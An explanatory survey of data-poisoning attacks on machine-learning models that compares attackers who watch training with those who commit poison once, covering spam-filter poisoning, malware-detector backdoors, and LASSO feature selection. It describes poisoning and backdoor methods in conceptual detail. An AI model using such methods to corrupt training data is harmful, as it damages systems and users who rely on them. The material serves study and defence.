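# White-box adaptive and gray-box non-adaptive poisoning attacks: what each attacker knows and can achieve

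## The two attackers and the two games

Data poisoning means corrupting part of a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model learns. A spammer can do it by sending mail to a filter that retrains on the messages it receives. A website owner can do it by posting text where the builders of a language model will collect it. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. The attackers researchers have considered since then differ in how much they know about the victim and whether they can observe its training and add more poison in response. One extreme is an attacker who reads the model's internal numbers during training and chooses new poison accordingly. A more ordinary attacker knows what data the victim uses and how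 the victim trains, but plants poison only once and observes nothing afterward. How much an attacker gains by observing training depends on how training works.

### Training, seeds and poison

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process that sets them. In linear regression, one of the simplest cases, the model predicts a number, such as the price of a house, from a list of features $x$ by computing $w \cdot x + b$. Its parameters are the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and training finds the values that minimize the average squared error on the training examples. The quantity to be minimized is called the loss. A neural network has far more parameters and no formula for the best ones, so it is trained in steps. The program starts from random parameters, takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which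 the loss on that batch falls most steeply, moves the parameters slightly in that direction, and repeats with the next batch.

The randomness in training comes from the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The program generates both from a random seed, a number that determines everything in the run that looks random. In principle, running the same program on the same data with the same seed produces the same parameters. A different seed produces different parameters, which change some of the model's answers.

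A poisoner can change a model's parameters only through its training data. NIST uses a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks in which the attacker controls the parameters directly. The poisoner adds or modifies examples, up to a limit called the poisoning budget, and the victim then trains the model on them. Studies rarely set the budget above a fifth of the training set because, as Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues explained in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), an attacker can plausibly control only a small share of the contributors in settings such as crowdsourcing. Their attack on a regression model that sets doses of the drug Warfarin changed the dose for 75% of patients, by 93.49% on average. That attack aimed to cause errors on all inputs, but other attackers want the model to get one chosen input wrong, or they plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an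 input contains the attacker's trigger.

### What the attacker knows and what it hears back

The white-box adaptive attacker sees the model's current parameters and can choose further poison in response. The gray-box non-adaptive attacker knows the data and the training algorithm but must choose all its poison in advance, without feedback.

These definitions distinguish the attackers by both their knowledge and their feedback. Knowledge is what an attacker has before it acts, such as the training data, the algorithm or the parameters of an existing model. Feedback is what it receives between rounds of poisoning, which may be nothing, the model's outputs or its parameters. An attacker can have a lot of one and none of the other.

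An attacker may download a published model that a company is about to fine-tune, meaning train further on its own data. The attacker can then read every parameter but may get only one chance to tamper with the company's data. An attacker who sees the parameters once and cannot act again is well informed but not adaptive. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes this case and classifies it as gray-box because the fine-tuning data stay hidden.

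An attacker can also get feedback without seeing the model's parameters. Zhao and colleagues' survey covers PoisonRec, an attack on recommender systems whose workings the attacker cannot see. The attacker plants some poison, observes how the system responds, and uses reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) to improve the next round. The gap between this kind of feedback and direct access to the parameters varies. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) assumes the attacker can see the parameters, on the grounds that someone with enough side knowledge can infer hidden parameters just by querying a model.

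Experiments that compare a white-box attacker with a gray-box one often change knowledge and feedback together. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) studies a shared model that keeps adapting to its users' inputs after release. Its white-box attacker sees the current parameters, the honest users' samples, and the gradients, which are the directions in which the model is about to move. Its gray-box attacker sees none of these and works from a surrogate model that stands in for the victim. The white-box attack did more damage, but the experiment does not separate the effect of seeing the parameters from the effect of seeing other users' data, which an attacker could in some settings obtain without seeing the model.

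### One move, then training

In the static game the attacker moves once, before training, and the learner then trains. Write $D$ for the clean data, $P$ for the poison, $\mathcal{B}$ for the set of poisons the budget allows, $L$ for the learner's loss, and $J(\theta)$ for what the attacker gains if the learner ends up with parameters $\theta$. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{B}} \; J(\theta^*(P)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} L(D \cup P, \theta).$$

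The attacker's optimisation problem contains the learner's. The learner takes the poisoned data as given and finds the parameters with the lowest loss, and the attacker chooses the poison knowing that the learner will respond this way. Jagielski and colleagues use this form, with $J$ as the model's loss on clean examples held out of training. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts and a follower sees the action and gives its best reply. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) analyse poisoning in those terms in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The two players' aims need not be exactly opposed, because the learner wants a low loss on its training data, poison included, while the attacker cares about inputs on which the learner has not trained.

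The problem is hard because a poisoned example affects $J$ only by way of retraining. To know how a small change in the poison would change the damage, the attacker needs the product of two rates:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial P} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta^*} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial P}.$$

The attacker can compute the left-hand factor from the current model. The other factor, how the trained parameters would change if the poison changed, takes a lot of computation. To get it, Jagielski and colleagues' attacker trains a copy of the model on the data plus a first guess at the poison. It then moves one poisoned point slightly in the direction that raises the error, retrains, and goes on to the next point. It stops when further moves no longer change the result.

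All of this happens on the attacker's own computer, and the victim takes no part. Although it looks like a long exchange between attacker and learner, the finished poison is a single move, however many times the attacker retrains its copy. Oddly, Jagielski and colleagues grant their white-box attacker the victim's trained parameters in addition to the data and the algorithm, but the procedure does not take them as input. It starts from the data, the learner's loss, the attacker's objective and an initial guess, and it computes whatever parameters it needs.

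### Moves in every round

The dynamic game runs over several rounds. At the start of round $t$ the model has parameters $\theta_{t-1}$. The attacker looks at the history $h_t$, which contains the parameters and the data so far, and releases poison $P_t$. Other people's data $C_t$ arrive as well, and the learner updates the model:

$$P_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad \theta_t = F(\theta_{t-1},\; C_t \cup P_t,\; s_t).$$

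Here $F$ is the update rule, $s_t$ is the randomness from the seed in that round, and $\pi$ is the attacker's policy, a rule for choosing poison based on what it observes. In the dynamic game the attacker looks for the policy with the highest expected gain, whereas in the static game it chooses the poison directly. Bose and colleagues study a version in which the model updates after every example and each example has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker. They let the attacker use the whole history of training up to that point, but it needs only the current parameters because the game is a Markov decision process, a sequence of choices in which the current state contains everything relevant about the past.

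The order of moves matters in both games, and intuitions from other attacks on machine learning can mislead. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, discussed adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs after training to fool a finished model. He observed that a white-box attack of this kind implies that the defender has already moved, since the model must exist before the attacker can read it. He also thought the order nearly decides the outcome. The defender usually wins by training on the attacks if the attacker goes first, but defence becomes extremely difficult when the attacker can react to it.

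Poisoning reverses the order, because the poison has to be in the data before the learner trains on them. In the static game, the attacker therefore leads, and the parameters it would most like to read do not exist when it acts. Reading them after training would help someone prepare an adversarial example, which is a different attack, but it is useless for poisoning unless more training follows. In the dynamic game, more training does follow. Each round's parameters are both the learner's response to the poison so far and the starting point for the next update, so the attacker alternates between leading and following.

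Moving first does not greatly handicap a poisoner if the learner responds mechanically, because the attacker can count on training to minimise the loss on whatever data it gets. This changes if the defender also takes poisoning into account. Lu and colleagues point out that a defender aware of the threat may move first instead, and their experiments show that the order affects the results significantly. A defender may also respond after the attacker has committed, as when the operator of a facial-recognition system trains a newer model on photographs that people altered to defeat an older one. It may also keep secret which data it trains on.

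### What feedback can be worth

Let both attackers face the same learner, with the same budget, the same knowledge at the outset and the same openings for poison in each round. The committed attacker's plan is then a list, $P_1, \dots, P_T$. Now take the policy that releases $P_1$ in round one, $P_2$ in round two and so on, whatever the parameters look like. This is a legitimate policy. It respects the budget and earns exactly what the plan earns. Every plan is therefore also a policy, and the best policy cannot do worse than the best plan:

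$$V_{\text{dynamic}} = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}[J] \;\ge\; \max_{P_1, \dots, P_T} \mathbb{E}[J] = V_{\text{static}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything the attacker does not know in advance. Because the inequality holds against any one training procedure, it also holds when the defender chooses the procedure that keeps the damage lowest.

However, the inequality compares the best that each attacker can do. An attacker who reads the parameters and chooses the largest immediate damage in every round may well do less damage overall than one who follows a good plan fixed in advance. The comparison also requires that both attackers have the same opportunities to insert poison. An experiment that gives the adaptive attacker extra opportunities as well as access to the parameters will overstate the value of that access.

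When is the gap zero? Suppose training is deterministic, which includes the case where the attacker knows the seed, and suppose the attacker knows all the data that will arrive. Take the best policy there is. The attacker knows the starting parameters, so it can look up what the policy would release in round one. It can then run the update rule itself to get the next parameters, look up the policy's answer to those, and carry on to the last round. At the end it holds a list of poisons. If it commits that list in advance, the real training run passes through exactly the parameters it computed, and the damage is the same as under the policy. The static value is then at least the dynamic value, and since it can never exceed it, the two are equal. Watching gains the attacker nothing because it could have worked out everything it would have seen. (It does need the computing power to repeat the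 victim's training. The argument is about information and leaves cost aside.)

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) rely on this situation in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* to compute the worst possible poisoning of small models. Their attacker knows the parameters at every step of training, which they say covers dynamic attackers who adapt as the model evolves. They can still solve the problem as a single maximisation over one altered dataset because they fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, and let the attacker know both, along with the data. Each guarantee therefore holds for only one particular seed. Each altered example also keeps one value for the whole of training. An attacker who could alter the same example again between passes over the data would have more moves than their attacker, who could not make up for that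 by knowing the seed.

A gap between the games must therefore come from something the attacker does not know when it commits. The unknowns include the seed, the defender's later decisions, such as adding a filter or taking smaller training steps, and, in a system that keeps collecting data, other people's contributions. An unknown matters only if the best poison depends on it. If the same poison is best under every seed, learning about the seed does not help the attacker, however much the parameters differ from run to run.

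The gap between the two attackers can be large. Suppose the victim will train with one of two equally likely seeds. Poison A succeeds only under seed 1, poison B succeeds only under seed 2, and the attacker's budget allows only one of them. An attacker who commits in advance wins half the time with either poison, and choosing at random does not help. Now suppose the victim trains in two stages and the attacker doesn't have to supply the poison until the second. The parameters after the first stage differ between the two seeds, so an attacker who reads them can tell which seed was used, supply the matching poison and win every time. With ten equally likely seeds and ten such poisons, the attacker who commits in advance would win one time in ten, while the one who reads the parameters would still always win.

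The adaptive attacker's advantage depends on when it reads the parameters, how well it can infer the seed, and how much poison the budget allows. An attacker who reads the parameters only after the second stage wins half the time, because it can no longer act on what it learns. One who sees only the model's outputs, but can guess the seed from them correctly 80% of the time, wins 80% of the time. If the budget allowed both poisons and they did not interfere with each other, the committed attacker could plant both and always win. The adaptive attacker's only advantage would then be that it needs less poison.

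Real networks do show this sort of dependence on chance. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of an image classifier's training data to make it put one chosen picture of a plane into a chosen wrong class. They used 100 pictures and nine wrong classes for each, which made 900 attacks, and ran each attack eight times from different random parameters. All eight trials succeeded in only 58.67% of the attacks, and fewer than two in five succeeded in 17.44%. The overall success rate was 78.94%, so an attacker who could see each run's parameters and choose the poison to suit them could have added at most about 21 percentage points. The gain might be smaller, because for some pictures there may be no poison within the budget that works from a bad start. Xu and colleagues did not test such an attacker.

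### What authors mean by the labels

Not everyone in the poisoning literature follows these definitions, and authors use "white-box" and "gray-box" for quite different attackers. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and lists the training data, the architecture (the layout of the model) and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of the training steps), but not the trained parameters. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), which presents a method for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, includes the trained parameters as well.

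The same type of attacker has been called black-box, gray-box and white-box. It knows how the victim trains and has data from the same source as the victim's, but has neither the victim's examples nor the trained parameters. Jagielski and colleagues used "black-box" for almost exactly this attacker. Two years later, *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) made the same assumptions, called them gray-box, and added a footnote saying that the earlier paper had mislabelled its attack. Alina Oprea is an author of both papers. Wen and colleagues are not quite consistent themselves, since they state in one paragraph that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and in the next that it has no information about the algorithm. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), on backdoors, uses "white-box" for an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and data distribution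 and can do nothing except poison.

"Data-oblivious" is a plainer name than "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the distribution the data come from but not the examples drawn. This attacker knows less than the gray-box non-adaptive attacker, who has the data themselves, and using the same label for both hides the difference. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), for example, uses "gray-box" for an attacker who turns files into features in about the same way as the defender and works against a proxy model, while the defender's training set stays private.

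| Work | Label it uses | Training data | Victim's trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sosnin and colleagues | white-box | known | known at every training step |
| *FedPoisonTTP* | white-box | other users' samples known | current values known |
| Jagielski and colleagues | white-box | known | known, but the attacker moves once |
| Xu and colleagues | white-box | known | not among the things known |
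| *The Eminence in Shadow* | white-box | distribution known | not among the things known |
| Wen and colleagues | gray-box | substitute data from the same distribution | unknown |
| *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* | gray-box | private, some public data available | proxy model instead |
| Jagielski and colleagues | black-box | substitute data | unknown, estimated from the substitute |

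Of the five white-box attackers in the table, only those in the top two rows can respond to parameters as they change. Xu and colleagues' attacker, who knows the data and the training scheme and moves once, fits the definition of the gray-box non-adaptive attacker. The gray-box label is also broad by itself. *SoK*, a review of backdoor defences by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), uses it for anything that is neither white-box nor black-box.

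"Adaptive" has two meanings. In the dynamic game, it describes an attacker who responds to what the model has learned. In much of the security literature, it describes one who knows which defence the victim uses and designs the attack to get past it. NIST uses the second meaning and treats knowledge of the defence as part of white-box knowledge. Abad and colleagues also use the second meaning in their review of 183 published defences, where they found that about 58% consider an adaptive attacker. The share was higher at security conferences (roughly 67%) than at AI conferences (around 55%). These figures don't measure how many defences consider an attacker who watches training. "Dynamic" is also ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues apply it both to PoisonRec, which responds to the victim, and to backdoors whose trigger varies from one input to the next, which an attacker can prepare without observing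 the victim.

An attacker can adapt in either of the two ways without the other. One attacker may learn that the victim discards outlying examples, craft poison that sits close to the ordinary data, plant it all on one day and make no later changes. Abad and colleagues would call that attacker adaptive, although it plays the static game. Another may read the parameters after every update and choose its next example accordingly, without ever finding out that a filter is discarding half of its poison.

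## Spam filters and malware detectors that retrain on what they receive

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the free spam filter POPFile, attacked his own program in 2004 to find out what a spammer gains from knowing which messages get through. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that the passive attack, which lacked this feedback, failed, while the active attack, which used it, worked but was impractical.

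### Ten thousand messages to one inbox

POPFile is a Bayesian filter, a type that spread after Paul Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, argued that spammers can get around any other barrier but still have to deliver their message. The filter splits each message into words and counts how often each word has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, known as ham. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, give the basic score of a word $w$ in SpamBayes, a similar program, as

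$$P(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}.$$

Here $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training data, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of each that contain the word $w$. A word found in 30% of spam and 10% of ham scores 0.75. To classify a new message, the filter combines the scores of its words. When the user corrects a mistake, the filter updates its counts, so the counts are its parameters and each correction is a small training step. POPFile works similarly, except that it counts every repetition of a word within a message.

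In the passive test, Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. Most dictionary words are uncommon, and the ones a filter has seen before probably came from other spammers' padding. The names of the recipient's friends or the jargon of their job would help, but a stranger doesn't know them.

To find words that would get spam past a filter, Graham-Cumming sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time with a fixed number of random words added, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). Each copy also contained a web bug, an image stored on the sender's server. When a mail program displayed the message, it fetched the image, so the sender could see that this copy had arrived. Graham-Cumming used the results to train a second, "evil" Bayesian filter to learn which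 words were associated with delivery. He found a small set of words that could get a spam message past POPFile.

At a success rate of 0.04%, a spammer needs to send about 2,500 messages for each one delivered, at least until the second filter starts to help. A white-box attacker could have looked up the best words in POPFile's counts. In *spam classification breaker*, Becker (2004) quotes the programmer Tim Peters as saying that a spammer with that sort of access would "already own your machine".

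Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, thought the active attack took too much effort to use on one person but might be worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter. The attack is also easy to stop, because the attacker gets no feedback if the mail program doesn't load remote images. Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, noted that a Windows XP update made Outlook Express block remote images from unknown senders by default.

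Background knowledge could replace some of the feedback. In an online discussion of the test, a reader suggested collecting words from web pages that mention the victim's email address. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried this on himself and that around 40% of the uncommon words he found were "pure ham". The method was less effective than the active attack, but he considered it practical. Some filters were also much easier to fool without feedback. Wittel and Wu added 100 common English words to a spam message in 1,000 different ways, and SpamBayes accepted 943 of the results as ham, while a filter called CRM114 accepted none. (Critics objected that the test messages had unusually little header information, which most filters rely on.)

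Spam researchers call both of Graham-Cumming's attacks Bayesian poisoning, but neither changed POPFile's training. Only the attacker's own filter learned from the 10,000 messages. The test therefore shows that feedback helps a spammer get past an existing filter, not that it helps corrupt the filter's next version. If the recipient had marked the delivered messages as spam, POPFile would have learned to treat the words the attacker had found as signs of spam.

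### Attacks that change the counts

Graham-Cumming's 2006 article also describes an attack that does alter training. He used a standard Bayesian filter that retrained on every message, using its own classification as the label, and sent it spam messages that each contained one invented eight-letter word. These messages increased the total spam in the training data without increasing the counts of real spam words, so the scores of all those words fell. With 100 such messages for every real spam message, 341,700 in all, the filter's catch rate fell from 99.80% to about 97%, and 101 real spam messages got through. The attack needed no feedback, but he judged it impractical too.

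Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, used three messages and the user's own corrections to poison a spam filter. They sent POPFile three spam messages that repeated the words "thanks", "next" and "end" a thousand times each. The innocent words got the messages through the filter. When the user correctly marked them as spam, POPFile added the thousands of repetitions to its spam counts, and it then classified an ordinary thank-you note as spam. Guillion and Graham-Cumming had chosen the three words to match that note, but they pointed out that a spammer who sent hundreds of messages could hit on such words by chance.

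Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation retrains the SpamBayes filter periodically, for example every week, on everyone's mail. Their attacker sends messages full of words that are likely to appear in legitimate mail, and the organisation correctly labels them as spam. When these messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, and each contained 90,000 words taken from online discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the messages are so long. When they made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail together.

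Watching the filter helps this attacker only if a limit on message length forces a choice among words. Nelson and colleagues showed that adding a word to the attack does not change the scores of other words, and that raising a word's score never makes a message look less like spam. The best attack message therefore contains every word the victim's legitimate mail might use, whatever the filter's current counts. Even with a length limit, knowing the victim's mail may help just as much as watching the filter. In a second experiment, the attacker wanted to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid, and could guess 30% of its words. With 300 attack messages added to a mailbox of 5,000, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the targets.

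The same knowledge made the attack harder to detect. One defence trained small filters with and without each incoming message and discarded messages that made the filter noticeably worse. In a small trial, it flagged every message from the broad attack and no ordinary spam. It could not identify the messages aimed at a single email, because they would affect how the filter treated mail that had not yet arrived.

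### A malware detector that takes in new files

Malware changes quickly, so developers also retrain malware detectors on recent samples. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) identifies the effort of labelling as the main obstacle, since an expert must take each file apart or a machine must run it in isolation for some time. Automatic labelling takes less effort, but an attacker can try to fool the labeller.

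*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* studies an attack on a malware detector that retrains on newly collected files. The attacker uses the same feature extraction as the defender but shares little else with it. The attacker trains a proxy model on public data, alters malicious files until the proxy classifies them as benign, and releases them where the defender collects new samples. The proxy detects 76.8% of malware, compared with 94.7% for the defender's model. The study models a static game in which the defender retrains only once.

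A labelling step marks each new file as benign or malicious, or sets it aside. The researchers compared training on poisoned files labelled benign with training on poisoned files labelled correctly. The detector's performance stayed stable when the labels were correct. When they were wrong, the most lightly altered files did the most harm. These files made up 2.85% of the training data and cut the share of malware caught from 94.7% to 86.0%. That drop assumes the labelling has already failed, and the experiment does not show how often an attacker could make it fail.

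The retrained detector could still tell malware from benign files almost as well as before. Its ROC AUC, the probability that it gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random benign one, barely changed from 0.992. But the cutoff score for flagging a file rose from 0.60 to 0.79, and the false alarm rate fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. The cutoff probably rose because the lightly altered files still looked like malware but had benign labels, and the procedure for setting it was designed to limit false alarms. If so, the defender could undo much of the damage by setting the cutoff on files whose labels it trusts.

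The proxy's verdicts poorly predicted which poison would work. The lightest alterations changed its verdict on only 2.9% of the malicious files, while the heaviest changed it on 50.8%. Yet when the most heavily altered files made up 6.73% of the training data, the detector still caught 93.1% of malware. A proxy can help an attacker find files that pass inspection, but its verdicts do not show how those files affect training. White-box access to a different type of detector did not help much either, since attacks that used its internals got only 0.3% of files past the proxy.

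The researchers also tested a filter made of three models that examine different aspects of a file and must all agree before it enters training. The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files but also discarded 15.5% of the clean data. Those heavily altered files were poison that did relatively little harm.

Correct labels do not rule out every attack on such a system. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) considers a defender whose staff label every training file correctly. The attacker knows 10% of the original training data and tries to plant a backdoor. It uploads harmless software with a trigger in it to platforms where the defender collects samples, so that the retrained detector will pass malware with the same trigger. The defender retrains on the files that look least like its old data, and analysts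 inspect the most unusual new files. The attacker therefore wants its poison to look unusual enough to be used for retraining, and its later malware to look ordinary enough to avoid inspection.

### What outsiders can find out

The feedback from deployed filters is mostly verdicts. A spammer may learn from a web bug that a message arrived, or from an error message from the receiving server that it did not. Wittel and Wu pointed out that a spammer can also open an account with the target organisation and send test messages to it. They added that a web bug can mislead the spammer, because it shows only that something opened the message, which the filter may still have marked as spam.

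Malware authors have better sources of information. According to research cited in *Trident* (2026), they often submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal, which runs a file through many companies' products, and revise them until nothing detects them. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, described underground services that do this testing for them. The verdicts help an attacker evade the current detector, but they are much weaker evidence of whether earlier poison worked, because other people's files could equally have changed a verdict after retraining.

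Outsiders have attacked the training data of real security systems. Bursztein reported at least four large attempts to shift Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which attackers supplied wrong labels by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He advised defenders to limit how much any small group can contribute to training, compare each new model with the previous one before releasing it, and give outsiders as little feedback as possible, as late as possible.

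A more damaging case occurred in March 2013, when Microsoft's antivirus software wrongly flagged three legitimate programs, including a printer installer. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft fixed them within eight hours. The day before, someone had fed Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of harmless files designed to trigger false detections. Those systems produced detection signatures rather than adjusting a model's weights, but it was the same kind of attack, because outsiders' files determined what the next version would block.

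The first wrong detections had appeared within a day, and the attacker apparently continued with different methods. Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, counted about 300 crafted files between 6 March and 12 April and about 2,000 of a new type from 29 April onward, all submitted through VirusTotal. They assumed that the attacker was looking for gaps in Microsoft's automation with the first wave and for weaknesses in its signatures with the second. Antivirus companies shared the files, and two of them ended up in an independent laboratory's test set. If Batchelder and Jia were right about the purpose, this attacker was playing a dynamic game without access to the system's internals.

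### One retraining after another

Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to add poison, and the attacker can plan the whole schedule in advance, without any feedback. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies a detector that learns the normal pattern of network traffic from one week's data and flags departures from it in the next. The attacker adds junk traffic so that a later flood will look normal. Raising traffic on the affected links by an average of 10% for one week increased the detector's rate of missed attacks from 4% to 24%. Raising it by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evasion. Part of the difference may come from the larger total, since three rises of 5% compound to nearly 16%. Retraining also helps the slower attack, because each week's detector accepts the previous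 week's junk as normal.

If a filter only counts words in correctly labelled mail, an attacker gains nothing just by spreading the poison out over time, because the final counts don't depend on the order in which messages arrive. Order matters when the current filter affects what it trains on next. For example, if users correct only mistakes, a poisoned message enters training only when the current filter misclassifies it, and an attacker who can test the filter is more likely to write such a message. Detectors that train on their own labels for new files create a similar loop. *ADAPT* (2025) presents such a detector and lists the risk that poison will lead it to reinforce its own errors over successive updates.

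If a detector retrains daily and the attacker learns the results two weeks later, the attacker must send fourteen batches of poison before finding out what the first one did. Frequent retraining can also make the attacker's information out of date. Graham-Cumming cited 2005 experiments in which Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek used feedback to find words that got spam past a filter. The attacks were very effective until the filter retrained, and retraining stopped them even when the new training data contained poison.

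## Hiding the training data: feature selection and corrupted samples

A spammer usually knows what kind of mail a filter trains on but has never seen the individual messages. In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) studied how much seeing the individual training examples helps an attacker. They compared a data-oblivious attacker, who knows the learning algorithm and the data distribution, with a data-aware attacker, who also sees the training sample before choosing the poison.

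Both attackers play the static game, and the data-aware attacker is the same as the gray-box non-adaptive attacker. Any difference in what the two can achieve therefore measures how much knowing the data helps an attacker who gets no feedback.

### How LASSO selects features

Deng and colleagues studied feature selection, the task of finding which of many measurements matter. A medical researcher may have readings on thousands of genes from a couple of hundred patients and want to find the few genes that affect how severe a disease becomes. The attacker might be a drug company that wants an irrelevant gene on the list to help it sell a medicine.

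LASSO, a standard method for this task, is linear regression with a charge for using weights. Let $X$ be a table with $n$ rows (patients) and $p$ columns (features), and let $Y$ be the list of outcomes. LASSO finds the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\|Y - X\theta\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} |\theta_j|.$$

The first term is the squared error of ordinary regression. The second term grows with the size of the weights, at a rate set by $\lambda$, and makes LASSO set many weights to exactly zero. LASSO selects the features whose weights are not zero.

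To get selected, a feature must be correlated with whatever the other features fail to explain. Let $r_i$ be the error that the fitted model makes on row $i$, and let

$$c_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} X_{ij}\, r_i.$$

LASSO leaves feature $j$ at zero as long as $|c_j|$ is below $\lambda$. The attacker adds rows with a 1 in column $j$, a 0 in every other column, and an outcome of 1 or −1 to match the sign of $c_j$. Each row raises $|c_j|$ by one, so the attack needs about $\lambda - |c_j|$ rows. If $\lambda$ is 50, getting a feature with $|c_j| = 5$ selected takes 45 rows, but only five if $|c_j|$ is already 45. An irrelevant feature can start that close to $\lambda$ only because of chance variation in the sample.

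Deng and colleagues framed the comparison as two games between the attacker and a challenger, who plays the honest side. The data-oblivious game works as follows.

1. The attacker, who knows the algorithm and the distribution, submits $k$ poisoned rows.
2. The challenger draws $n$ clean rows from the distribution.
3. The challenger runs LASSO on the clean rows alone, and again with the poison added.
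4. The attacker wins if the two runs select different features.

In the data-aware game, the challenger draws the clean rows first and shows them to the attacker, who then submits the poison. Everything else is the same. Both games limit the size of the entries in a poisoned row, because otherwise one row with enormous entries could outweigh the rest of the sample.

### One column among thousands

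Whether the attacker wins can depend on the order of those two moves. Deng and colleagues proved that, for any number of poisoned rows $k$, there is a feature-selection problem in which no data-oblivious attacker wins more than 1% of the time, while a data-aware attacker wins at least 99% of the time. The same result holds for any other two probabilities. On clean data from such a problem, LASSO finds the right features with high probability.

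The theorem assumes that the attackers can only add rows and that the clean features are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Deng and colleagues also choose the number of rows, the number of features and the spread of the feature values to suit $k$ and the two probabilities. The result therefore proves that a large gap can exist but does not show how often one occurs.

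The gap arises because there are so many columns. Call a feature unstable if, in the sample at hand, $k$ poisoned rows are enough to get it selected. Suppose each irrelevant feature has a one-in-10,000 chance of being unstable, and there are 50,000 of them. The chance that at least one is unstable is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{50{,}000} \approx 99.3\%.$$

The data-aware attacker computes $c_j$ for every column and attacks the largest. The data-oblivious attacker can work out that an unstable feature almost certainly exists, but all the irrelevant columns come from the same distribution, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. A guess succeeds about once in 10,000 tries. Spreading the poison over many columns does not help, because the limit on each row forces the attacker to divide a fixed total among them. The two attackers would submit the same kind of rows, and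 differ only in that the data-aware attacker can use the sample to find which column to put the 1 in.

Deng and colleagues kept this attack fixed and varied how much of the sample the attacker could see, from 0% to 100% of the rows in steps of five percentage points. The attacker picked the feature that looked most unstable in those rows, and the researchers counted how many poisoned rows the attack needed. On Gaussian data with 300 rows and 500,000 features, an attacker who saw nothing needed far more poisoned rows on average than one who saw everything, and the number fell gradually as the attacker saw more.

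Two medical datasets gave similar results. One had 19,993 gene readings from 187 smokers, some of whom had lung cancer, and the other had 5,748 readings from 171 patients tested for heart disease. Even an attacker who knew half of the rows could not identify the most unstable feature. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images in which each pixel was a feature, the amount of poisoning needed fell much faster as the attacker saw more of the data. Deng and colleagues attribute this to MNIST being less noisy.

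Part of the rapid improvement on MNIST may also come from learning about digits in general, which a data-oblivious attacker is supposed to know about already. In real data the features are not interchangeable, and some pixels are easier to add than others in almost any sample of digits. An attacker who knew the distribution would know which ones, but an attacker who sees no rows and picks a column at random, as in the Gaussian experiment, does not.

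The same problem affects a second theorem in the paper, about classifiers. The data are points in a plane, a line through the centre separates the two classes, and the learner picks the line that makes the fewest training errors. If a fraction $\eta$ of the sample is poison, a data-aware attacker can raise the error rate in proportion to $\eta$, while a data-oblivious one can raise it on average only in proportion to $\eta^2$. With the constants in the proof and a large sample, 2% poison lets the data-aware attacker add about 1 percentage point of error and the data-oblivious attacker at most about 0.08.

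However, the data-oblivious attacker in this theorem knows neither the sample nor the true line. The data-aware attacker uses the sample mainly to locate the line, then places wrongly labelled points along it. Someone who knew the line but had never seen the sample could put the poison in almost the same place. The LASSO theorem is better evidence about how much seeing the sample helps an attacker, because its data-oblivious attacker knows the whole distribution.

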